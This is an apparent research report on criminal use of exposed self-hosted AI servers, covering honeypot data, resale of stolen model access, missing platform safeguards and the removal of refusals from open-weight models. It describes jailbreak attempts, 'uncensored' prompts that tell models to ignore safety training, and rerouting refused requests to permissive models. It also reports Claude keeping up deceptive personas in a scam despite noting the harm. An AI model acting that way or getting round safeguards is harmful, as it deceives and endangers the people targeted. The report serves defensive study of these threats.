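According to commentary on GreyNoise's findings, another company, Defused, had reported similar probing a day earlier. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the same question in separate decoy logs and read it as a search for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." His short note gives no addresses or totals, so the senders could have been different people using the same script. HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI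 infrastructure* (2026) reports that scanners were still looking for gateways in May, with 3,861 requests seeking open access to Anthropic's models through them. All the requests came from three addresses at Pfcloud, the hosting company behind one of the two addresses GreyNoise reported.

### Scanner and validator in Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar's decoys were running that same winter. Cohen and Fogel report 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. (The web edition of their report gives the period as 40 days, which would average 875 a day, so the 972 figure probably covers about 36 days.) They also describe a division of labour that GreyNoise's data could not show.

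Cohen and Fogel describe a scanner, a network of automated programs that searches for open model servers and lists them. A validator then tests the listed servers by trying dummy keys of the kind developers leave in unfinished set-ups, checking which models are available and assessing the quality of the answers. Cohen and Fogel tie the validator to silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to models, and named the whole arrangement Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

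On average, validation followed public scanning by two to eight hours, so a server opened in the morning for a quick test could be on a reseller's list by the evening. How much this delay reveals about the attackers depends on where the measurement starts. If it starts when a new server first appears in Shodan or Censys, a consistent delay of a few hours is good evidence that someone is watching the index. If it starts from any scan, the delay means little, because hundreds of addresses may scan a decoy in a day and almost every visit will come a few hours after one of those scans.

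Cohen and Fogel attribute the 35,000 sessions to several actors, including a separate campaign that looked for MCP servers. By late January that campaign accounted for 60% of attack traffic at Pillar's decoys. They believe a different group with different aims ran it and have found no confirmed link to silver.inc. SecurityWeek credited Operation Bizarre Bazaar with all 35,000 sessions. The operation's real figure must be lower, but Cohen and Fogel's summary of it does not give one.

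### One address in two investigations

One of GreyNoise's two addresses generated 30,514 of the 80,469 sessions. It lies in a range of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel tie to Operation Bizarre Bazaar and advise companies to block, and the web edition of their report names it as the validator. GreyNoise may therefore have been recording silver.inc's validator all along.

That may be right, but an address identifies a machine, not the person using it. Hosting companies rent out servers by the month or even the hour, and a new customer can get the previous one's address. Other people can also send traffic through a rented server, either by paying the customer or by breaking in. Sharing a block of addresses is even weaker evidence. Cohen and Fogel describe the network as "bulletproof" hosting, meaning that the host ignores complaints about its customers, and unrelated criminals choose such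 hosts for that reason.

The long record of attacks from the addresses GreyNoise reported could be the work of one busy group that tried 200 different flaws and then moved on to AI, or of a succession of tenants. Pillar and GreyNoise both saw the same address testing which models responded in the same few weeks, which favours a single actor. The case would be much stronger if the exact times and wording of the requests matched in both companies' logs. Pillar published nothing about GreyNoise's other address, which belonged to a different hosting company and generated most of the sessions. HoneyLabs' observations in May show only that Pfcloud still had customers looking for gateways, so they do not strengthen the link.

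### How few visitors use the model

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the largest and most recent set of decoys, which the fraud-detection company Vectoral launched in late October. The 14 decoys imitated Ollama, vLLM (another program for running models) and LiteLLM, a popular gateway. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

Of those requests, 76.5% were for model lists, version numbers or signs that the server was working. Another 7.5% were for files that might contain passwords or keys, and 6.4% were attempts to exploit software the decoys were not running, such as the website builder WordPress. These visitors were probably trying the same things on every machine they found and had no particular interest in AI.

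Visitors from only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything, and even they seem mostly to have been testing. The most common type of question was a riddle about how many sheep stay in a barn, and the numbers changed each time so that a decoy could not pass with a stored answer. One visitor sent the same multiplication 6,408 times. Visitors from just over 30 addresses tried to talk a model out of its refusals, and Lenhard thought one of these visitors clearly wanted help with hacking.

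Elzer and colleagues got a different result on this point. Their four decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses between late June and late September 2026. Requests for information about the server and its models made up 79% of the total, almost the same share as Vectoral's, but 1,013 addresses (36%) sent a request to generate text.

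The difference probably comes more from who was counted than from any change in behaviour. The Danish decoys listened only on Ollama's usual port, so most of their visitors had a reason to expect a model there. Vectoral's figure includes general-purpose intruders who would never have sent a prompt. Few of those who scan the internet therefore try out a model, but the proportion is much higher among those looking for Ollama.

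Most of the prompts that Elzer and colleagues recorded only tested the model. More than half were simple sums, and most of the rest asked the model to repeat a phrase, reverse a string of letters, say hello or describe itself. They counted 51 requests for computer code and 19 for harmful material such as drug recipes. They saw no one use the decoys to attack a third party, although Symantec and Zenity both report such attempts on their own decoys.

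These numbers are low partly because the Danish decoys had no model behind them. Two gave fixed replies, and the other two could also do basic arithmetic and repeat a phrase on request. A visitor who wanted phishing emails would have found out within a question or two that the server was useless, and would have left before asking for any. The logs are therefore good evidence of how visitors test a server, but they reveal little about what visitors do with one that passes.

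### From decoys to real servers

Honeypots provide their strongest evidence on whether strangers will find an open server. A scanner cannot tell a decoy from a real server before contacting it, so scanners that find decoys will also find real servers, at least on the same kind of network and the same port. The evidence on speed is nearly as good. Lenhard measured the first malicious request arriving within five hours, in line with Pillar's two to eight hours, although he concludes that scanners will find an open server "within minutes".

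That reasoning works best for servers in data centres. More than three quarters of the requests that Elzer and colleagues recorded went to their two cloud decoys, although the two on the university network were otherwise identical. Many of the addresses in the January warning were on home and telecom networks, but none of the Danish decoys were. A home computer might attract less attention than a rented server, but nobody has published a comparison.

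Decoys can't show how many real owners have had their models used, because they record only what attackers do on the decoys themselves. The 630 addresses that Lenhard lists as using a model without permission could belong to people who had found nothing else that week, or to people with thousands of working servers. The visitors are also a skewed sample, because the sheep riddle shows that some attackers already screen out decoys, and those who do it well leave little behind except a quick check. Rapid7's November scan of real servers comes closer to a count of victims than any decoy. It found signs of strangers in more than half of the model lists, although those signs show only that someone had been there.

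The totals are hard to compare even with one another.

| Observer | Period | What the decoys recorded | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | 62 in the callback campaign, 2 in the search for gateways |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Several actors |
| Zenity Labs | February to June 2026 | About 60,000 checks that a model was working and 31,000 requests for model lists | Over 1,400 |
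| Elzer and colleagues | June to September 2026 | 290,887 requests | 2,793 |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | 11,312 |

These totals are not evidence of a growing threat, even though the two most recent are by far the largest. GreyNoise counted sessions, and a session can contain several requests. The prompts it lists add up to 88,570, more than the number of sessions in the campaign. The observers also ran different numbers of decoys. Per decoy, the Danish study recorded about 870 requests a day and Vectoral about 1,090, a small difference given that a single address sent 63,690 requests to one of the Danish decoys. HoneyLabs also saw no clear growth from March to mid-May, when roughly 50 to 80 addresses a week contacted Ollama's port.

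Some of this traffic is also not criminal. Researchers who count open servers contact decoys too, and some of these researchers behave just like an attacker's validator. Censys sent two test questions to the models it found in September 2025, and Cisco and Intruder did something similar. A decoy that received one of those questions would have logged a stranger using a model without permission. Elzer and colleagues therefore warn against treating all traffic as malicious. Zenity Labs acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques, but infers a broader malicious campaign from the volume of traffic and the bad reputation of nine of its ten busiest addresses.

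Most of these observers sell protection against what they describe. Pillar's report ends with a section on how Pillar helps, Zenity says it builds its product's detection rules from its decoys, and Vectoral set up its network to supply data for its fraud models. Their commercial interest shows mainly in their wording, such as describing a request for a list of models as part of an "attack session". It does not seem to have distorted the basic counts, because the one university study, which was noncommercial, found almost the same share of harmless-looking inventory requests as Vectoral did.

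## Who pays for stolen model use, and how access is resold

The January warning is based partly on cost. SentinelOne writes that an attacker can send work to exposed hosts "at zero marginal cost". Each extra message is free to the attacker because the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. SentinelOne calls this "a substantial operational advantage" for spam, phishing and disinformation, which need text in bulk.

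Its size depends on what the attacker would otherwise have paid. SentinelOne gives no prices or speeds, so the example below assumes round numbers.

### What 100,000 messages are worth

Suppose a spammer wants 100,000 different messages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) each, or 20 million tokens in total. If an exposed host running a small model writes 50 tokens a second, it would need about 4.6 days. A hundred such hosts working at the same time would need about 67 minutes. If a commercial service charges 10 cents per million tokens for a similar model, the whole batch would cost $2.

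The owner also loses little. A graphics card that draws 300 watts for 4.6 days uses about 33 kilowatt-hours, which costs $5 at 15 cents each. On these assumptions, the owner loses more than the thief saves, because a commercial service handles many requests at once and produces more text with the same electricity. If the work is spread over a hundred hosts, each owner loses 5 cents. Someone who rents a server at a fixed monthly price pays nothing extra and might notice only that the model had become slow.

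These inputs could be several times too high or too low without changing the result much. At ten times the assumed price, the spammer would still save only $20.

"Zero marginal cost" also leaves out the work and expense of finding servers, testing them and replacing the many that disappear. Even a cheap rented server for scanning costs a few dollars a month, so for a single batch of spam from a small model, stealing model use probably costs more than buying it. An attacker who already has a list of working servers saves money, but not much.

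Under the same assumptions, one host running nonstop for a month would produce about 130 million tokens, worth $13. All 23,000 hosts in the January study's persistent core would produce about $300,000 worth a month. The real figure could be far lower, because some of those hosts may be decoys and the owners need their machines for part of the day. The few hosts with large models would raise it.

### Staying out of an AI company's sight

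For someone who needs only a small model, anonymity is probably worth more than the $2. A commercial service can link each request to a paying customer, but an exposed Ollama server requires no account and by default does not record prompt text. Clark of Sysdig describes this kind of capacity as "unmetered and unattributed".

Techzine, reporting on research by Google, writes that a China-linked group called UNC6508 runs open-weight models on compromised machines to evade monitoring by commercial services. The case is evidence that attackers want to avoid monitoring, but since the group broke into those machines, it doesn't show attackers using servers that owners left open.

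An attacker can also avoid that monitoring without stealing anything, by running a downloaded model on an ordinary gaming computer. The main advantage of exposed hosts is speed, since a hundred of them can finish in an hour what one computer does in days.

Exposed hosts are also less private than they look, because the owner can record everything a stranger sends. Some of these owners are security companies. In June 2026, Sysdig captured the complete instructions of an attack program because its user was sending them to an Ollama server that Sysdig was monitoring.

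### When the savings become large

Costs rise with large models and with agents, programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. An agent typically resends its instructions and much of its history to the model at every step, so token use grows quickly. Suppose one run takes 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. The run costs $1 on a small model at 10 cents per million tokens and $50 on a leading commercial model at an assumed $5 per million. A hundred runs a day on the commercial model cost $5,000.

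Clark makes this argument about the program Sysdig caught in June. The program made hundreds of calls per attack, and the open server imposed "no quota and no invoice". The program also requested three commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that an Ollama server does not hold. Clark infers that the program could run on paid services and that its user had pointed it at a free server instead.

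That inference is convincing, but the saving may have been small. Three of the four open-weight models the program requested had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and at the prices assumed here, hundreds of calls to models of that size would cost about a dollar. The fourth, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed, would have cost more. The June case was not the only one. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three more operators who used the company's decoys to run agents between March and May.

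Anyone hoping to save a lot of money needs a large model, and few exposed hosts have one. The most expensive models, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, cannot be downloaded, so thieves will not find them running on other people's computers. To use those models, a thief needs someone else's paid account or a gateway connected to one.

### The silver.inc marketplace

The best-known reseller linked to exposed servers is silver.inc, the marketplace at the centre of Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Cohen and Fogel say it called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway" and sold access to more than 30 AI providers without their permission, at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

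Reports differ on how many models the shop offered. SecurityWeek wrote that it offered over 30, apparently confusing models with providers, each of which can offer many models. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Ollama*, a summary of reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, says the shop claimed to offer more than 50 models and traded under the name NeXeonAI.

Cohen and Fogel attribute the operation to someone who uses the names Hecker, Sakuya and LiveGamer101. Their most direct evidence is the shop's administration page, which displayed "Hiii I'm Hecker". They also connect silver.inc to nexeonai.com, a service that others had publicly accused of attacking its competitors' websites. The two sites used the same Cloudflare nameservers (the machines that direct visitors to a site) and the same DMARC records (settings that help mail systems reject forged email).

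The shared Cloudflare nameservers are weak evidence, because Cloudflare serves a huge number of sites and unrelated customers can end up on the same ones. Matching DMARC records would be stronger evidence if they sent reports to the same private address, but many sites copy a standard record, and Cohen and Fogel do not say which kind these were. If the shop traded as NeXeonAI, that connects the two sites more strongly than either technical match. Together, the clues make a reasonable case that one person or group ran both sites, but they identify the operator only by a nickname.

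When Cohen and Fogel published their findings on 28 January 2026, silver.inc was still operating. What happened to it afterward is unclear. Google's November 2026 list of resale sites names two others but not silver.inc. This is weak evidence that silver.inc closed, because a reseller can easily change its name and web address.

### What the resellers had in stock

Cohen and Fogel recorded silver.inc's infrastructure testing decoys that posed as open model servers, which is good evidence that it was looking for such servers. They do not describe a sale in which the shop provided access to one, or say how much of the access it offered came from self-hosted models and how much was stolen commercial access. A researcher could find out whether the shop resells access to self-hosted models by buying some and checking whether the requests reach a decoy.

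Judging by the prices, most of the revenue probably came from commercial models. A reseller charging half the price assumed earlier would take in $1 for 20 million tokens from a small open-weight model. Making a living that way would require a huge number of customers, who could each get the same tokens legally for $2. Half-price access to an expensive model is much easier to sell.

A dishonest reseller could still use self-hosted models as counterfeits of commercial ones. Cornelißen reports that 1,190 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers in Rapid7's November 2026 scan listed models named gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus together. None of these is an open-weight model, and the entries were probably small models under false names. A customer who paid for GPT-4o could get an answer from one of them and might not notice. No one has documented such a sale. The servers might also list these names because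 some software works only with particular model names, or because they are decoys using famous names as bait.

Visitors to decoys seem to worry about counterfeits. Lenhard quotes one who asked a decoy to name its underlying model and not to repeat "the alias I supplied". The visitor who sent the same multiplication 6,408 times wanted the answer in a fixed format that began "ROUTER_OK". A router here is a program that spreads requests over many model servers and needs to check regularly that each still works. The wording may mean that someone had added the decoy to such a pool of servers, which could have supplied paying customers or only its owner.

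Resellers also get access without using open servers or stolen keys. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, lists free trials, poorly protected customer-support bots, stolen credit cards and payments that the buyer later reverses. Lenhard also mentions accounts that resellers register in bulk. The shops often run on one-api or new-api, two legitimate open-source programs that distribute requests across a pool of accounts.

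Many customers want resold access for purposes other than the spam described in the January warning. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, drawing on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes developers in China who buy discounted access to American models that are restricted or unavailable there. According to Willison, others want cheap tokens or are collecting a model's answers to train another model. In 2024, Sysdig had already identified buyers in sanctioned countries and buyers whom an AI service had banned. The banned buyers come closest to the warning's concern, because resold access gets them around a platform safeguard, the ban.

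### Stolen cloud accounts and six-figure bills

The largest known losses come from stolen cloud accounts. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes attacks on companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access, according to figures from the report quoted in The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

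TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claimed costs can reach "six digits in six minutes", but Google's own wording is "in a matter of hours".

Bills can grow this fast because a cloud account isn't limited by a single graphics card, as an exposed host is. The cloud company supplies as much computing power as the account's limits allow, and thieves try to raise those limits. One of them signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose premium models. He or she also kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around usage limits, and checked the victim's billing page to see how much the theft had cost. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the victim had never used the AI services that the thieves switched on.

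Most of these thefts began with stolen cloud credentials. Some thieves collected keys that developers had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. A group that Google calls UNC6993 used a fake sign-up page to trick people into pasting in a token, which let the group into their accounts without a password. The group ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

Google also found a division of labour like the one at silver.inc. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that some groups break in while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for gateways that pool and resell stolen access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google concluded from the gap that Jet Night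 could make a profit only with stolen keys.

Google had better evidence of theft than Jet Night's low prices, since free trials and bulk accounts can also supply cheap access. Someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left a victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Jet Night also announced several outages on Telegram, probably because victims had found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

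If those calls produced the whole bill, each one cost nearly $2. At $5 per million tokens, that would be nearly 400,000 tokens per call, which is implausibly high for an average, so the bill probably covers more than those eight hours. Whatever period it covers, Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay it. The victim's loss can be many times what the reseller earns, because the reseller has no reason to economise on someone else's account.

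In a second case, an attacker registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of a company's internal systems. The attacker then routed the company's AI access through it to a resale operation called newapi.pro, whose customers used up the company's quota.

Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google doesn't give the number of victims or a total loss, so its figures describe large cases it selected, not averages. Duggan had earlier described another case, in which a thief used a key stolen from a non-profit that evaluates AI to spend about $600,000 over three weeks.

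Sysdig had warned of losses on this scale two years earlier. In May 2024 it estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day. By September, after more capable and expensive models had appeared, it put the potential cost at over $100,000 a day. Google's report includes actual charges of that size.

| Case | Loss to the owner | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 short messages from one exposed host | About $5 in electricity | Worked example with assumed inputs |
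| Exposed host writing non-stop for a month | About $32 in electricity | Same assumptions |
| Stolen cloud account, May 2024 | Up to $46,000 a day | Sysdig's worst-case model |
| Stolen cloud account, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig's estimate |
| UNC6993 | Over $100,000 | Charges reported by Google |
| Non-profit's stolen key | About $600,000 in three weeks | Case reported by Duggan |
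| Victim of a Jet Night supplier | Nearly $1 million | Charges reported by Google |

By this measure, a single victim of Jet Night's supplier lost about three times what the persistent core could produce in a month on the earlier assumptions. Resellers therefore have good reason to prefer a working cloud key to a list of home computers. Keys may also be getting scarcer or more popular, since Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026.

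Duggan lists exposed Ollama servers among the entry points Google describes, but neither Duggan nor Markovic links any of the large bills to such a server. A model running on a home graphics card is unlikely to cause its owner a million-dollar loss.

### Open servers with a paid account attached

The exception is an open server whose owner has signed it in to an Ollama account to use the larger models in Ollama's cloud (their names end in ":cloud"). Cornelißen explains that strangers could then use the account without exploiting a software flaw or stealing a key. The size of the owner's graphics card would no longer limit them.

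Rapid7 found a cloud model listed on 79% of open Ollama servers, or about 6,060 machines, but did not find out how many were signed in to an account. A listing does not prove that a server is signed in, because the owner might have tried a cloud model once and signed out, or a stranger might have added the entry. Other servers could be decoys, and according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* ("Exposed Ollama servers show signs of unauthorised activity"), Rapid7 warned that counts of exposed servers should leave out likely decoys.

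The number of usable accounts could therefore be anywhere from a handful to several thousand. If one listed server in twenty were signed in, anyone on the internet could use the accounts of about 300 owners. Sending each server a request for a cloud model would show which ones are signed in, but every successful test would use the owner's account without permission.

Ransomfeed also notes that Rapid7 found no successful abuse of an owner's subscription. This is only mildly reassuring, because a list of models would not normally reveal such abuse. It would show up in the account's usage history, which the owner and Ollama can check but a scanner cannot.

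How much an owner could lose depends on how the account is billed. With metered billing, the loss could grow until it reached a spending limit or the owner noticed. A subscription with a fixed allowance would prevent a six-figure debt, though strangers could still use up the allowance.

Some intruders appear to have wanted the account itself. On ten servers, Rapid7 found model names that contained a coded path to the file holding Ollama's private key, which identifies the server to Ollama's cloud. Cornelißen stresses that these names are evidence that someone tried to obtain a key, not that anyone succeeded.

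## Which safeguards are missing on a self-hosted model

A stranger who sends a request to someone else's Llama model may still get a refusal, because trained refusals come with the weights. The platform safeguards (accounts, usage limits, filters, monitoring and bans) are part of the hosted service, so they aren't included when someone downloads the model.

Trained refusals work on one conversation at a time, so they are a poor defence against fraud that looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like an ordinary role-play, and the deception was "not visible from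 inside any exchange". Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had noted the harm in its written reasoning.

Anthropic could still act, because it could see about 2.36 million messages and the accounts that sent them. Most of those accounts came through resale networks, which the company looks for regardless of what their customers write. If the studio had spread the same work across a hundred open servers, each server's owner would have had about 24,000 flirtatious messages and could not have seen the rest.

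### What a service can catch

Accounts let a provider link a customer's requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write love messages, which by themselves would have revealed little. They also used it to analyse their finances and to write daily reports listing each victim and the amount still to be extracted. Some users said they were scam workers, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI banned the accounts.

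Companies also use accounts to keep out users from whole countries, with less success. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but the people behind two influence campaigns used it through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how they posed as Americans and complained about data centres and tariffs in posts that few people engaged with.

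Usage limits restrict how much one account can do. An operation as large as the dating studio can get around them by opening many accounts, but that leaves a pattern for the company to find.

Filters, which AI companies often call classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers. They can block a request that the model would have answered. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that dozens of researchers were using to access Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm.

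Investigators also receive tips from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network, which OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and their own messages suggest they contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

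Companies that host AI models often ban accounts for misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a more recent example from August.

But a ban may not last. The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned within days, and later changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A criminal using a stolen key can also look like a paying customer. Hackers whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

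These cases are stronger evidence that companies can discover an operation than that they can stop it. Discovery is still valuable because it lets companies warn others and improve their filters. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and they cannot report misuse they missed.

### What takes their place on an exposed host

| Safeguard on a hosted service | What it can catch | What an exposed host has instead |
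|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Links between one customer's requests, and between related accounts | The visitor's internet address, if someone records it |
| Usage limits | Unusually heavy use | The speed of the hardware |
| Filters outside the model | Requests that the model would have answered | Nothing, unless the owner installs a filter |
| Monitoring and investigation | Fraud that shows only across many messages | An owner who may notice that the machine has become slow |
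| Bans | Every account the company can link to an operation | An owner who can block an address or close the endpoint |
| Updates after abuse | Repeat attempts, by any customer | Whatever updates the owner installs |

Some of the missing safeguards are available as separate software. When Reuters asked Meta about misuse, a spokesperson pointed to the company's Llama Protection tools, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management. These tools are optional, and an owner who has left a server open by accident is unlikely to have installed them.

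Updates are a problem even for owners who know about their servers. A hosted service can change its filters for all customers at once, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. Owners seldom update the software around the model either. For five known flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4% to 2.9% of the addresses with a vulnerable version later upgraded. Changes of address may have hidden some upgrades, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

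The owner of a private server can solve most of this problem without a fraud team by keeping the public out. AI companies need fraud teams because they serve the public. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of exposed network devices, recommends keeping model software on its local address where possible and putting any remote access behind a login or a VPN. With either measure, the model would still lack filters and monitoring, but only people the owner had let in could misuse it.

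### How many exposed hosts had their guardrails removed

SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the 175,108, with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety training. These are probably the "hundreds of instances" with guardrails explicitly removed that Reuters reported.

The figure is a lower bound because the researchers could read prompts for only about a quarter of the models. If they could also read prompts on only about a quarter of the hosts, and the prompts they couldn't read were similar, the total would be about 800 hosts, still under 0.5%.

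A prompt of this kind shows what the owner wanted, but a model trained to refuse may still refuse. The count also leaves out models whose weights someone has altered to remove the refusals, because they need no special prompt. SentinelOne and Censys collected the names of the models on each host, which often reveal such changes, but published no count of altered models.

The other figure, 7.5%, is easy to misread as the share of all exposed machines that were dangerous, which would be about 13,000 computers. It is actually the share of the readable prompts that the researchers judged could enable harm, and those prompts covered only a quarter of the models:

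0.25 × 0.075 = 0.01875, or about 1.9% of observed models.

The 1.9% figure is a share of models, and many hosts offered several, so it can't be converted into a number of computers without knowing how those models were distributed across hosts.

The true share could be higher than 1.9%. It would be about 7.5% if the other three quarters of the models had prompts much like the readable ones. But many of them probably had no stored prompt, since a model can run without one. Others may get their prompts from an app that sends them with each request, where a scan can't see them. The true share is therefore probably closer to 1.9% than to 7.5%, though the published data can't confirm this.

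The researchers' criteria for "potentially harmful" are also unclear. Reuters listed categories ranging from hate speech to fraud, but *Silent Brothers* does not include the 7.5% figure or explain how the prompts were judged. A prompt for a violent role-playing game and a prompt for writing scam emails could both have qualified.

The owner's prompt matters less to a hijacker than either figure suggests, because Ollama lets visitors send their own system prompt and download other models onto the machine. A server that held only a model with its safeguards intact could be running an altered one within hours. The 201 hosts are better evidence of what some owners wanted than of how many machines a criminal could use.

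### How durable trained refusals are

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them. In *TamperBench*, the largest recent test of such changes, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and found that no model's refusals survived. The team, led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit research group FAR.AI, presented the results in August 2026.

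They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Because a crude alteration can ruin a model's abilities, they counted an alteration only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. One version of Qwen3-8B gave answers that seemed very harmful, but its accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

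Even with that condition, all 21 models could be pushed above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, started at 0.64, so its refusals were already fairly weak.

Five of the 21 models were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Four gained little or nothing from the hardening. The fifth scored 0.12 lower than the unhardened model in the worst case, but few people would choose to use it, because even before any tampering its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the original.

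The team also applied seven published defences to three models. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. In the best case, the score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Retraining a model on harmless data made it more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions could therefore weaken its refusals without knowing it, and a count of servers with "uncensored" prompts would not include its server.

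University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among "the most popular" open-weight models, but all of them belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. In early tests, refusals were just as easy to remove from two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The results provide little evidence about the newest and largest open-weight models, but they apply well to exposed hosts, where small Llama and Qwen models are among the most common.

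Removing refusals takes some effort, since Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. But once one person succeeds, everyone else can download the result. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reported in May that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

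10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also found rapid growth, from about 89 newly altered models a month between January 2024 and late 2025 to about 338 a month after a free tool had automated the work. By March 2026, 10a Labs had counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary hardware. Copies remain available when a website removes the original. One account that had published 11% of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but more than 7,000 would remain under other names. Ollama's own model library offers more.

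*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 "uncensored" models a year earlier and found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them. This count is not evidence of a decline since then, because the studies define such models differently. The evidence of growth comes from NPR and 10a Labs, which each made comparable measurements over time.

Most of these downloads are not evidence of crime. Security researchers use altered models to study attacks, and some people want a chatbot that will write erotica. 10a Labs classified 1,643 applications built around altered models and judged 25% explicitly malicious. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. Of all the applications, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions.

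A more promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this prevents misuse more robustly, though it calls protections for open-weight models immature overall. This approach makes sense for rare knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to help against phishing or spam, because writing a fake email from a bank takes the same skills as writing a real one.

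### What a hijacked server adds for a criminal

If altered models are free to download, criminals have little need to use someone else's computer to escape safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. 10a Labs describes a company that openly charges 20 cents per million input tokens for access to a model with its refusals removed.

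Well-resourced groups already run their own models. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to build a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so the ban stopped the customer's development work with Claude but did not affect the system.

OpenAI reports a similar case involving a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models. OpenAI does not establish that one of these models planned the campaign, and the operation's staff could have planned it themselves. Either way, the campaign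 went ahead despite the refusal. The posts OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the most-watched video had four views.

These examples show that the objection is largely right. The safeguards are missing because the weights are open, so they would also be missing on a criminal's own computer. The January warning is therefore weakest where it suggests that hijacking is what lets criminals escape the platforms' rules.

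The case is incomplete, though, because many wrongdoers with access to local models still choose hosted ones. The two Chinese influence campaigns used ChatGPT even though capable Chinese models were free to download, and OpenAI said it could not determine why. The dating studio went to the trouble of renting access to Claude through resellers. Better writing and less technical work are plausible reasons, and both would also discourage criminals from using a small model on a stranger's graphics card. AI companies' reports can't show how many others chose local models, because each company sees only the people who use its own service.

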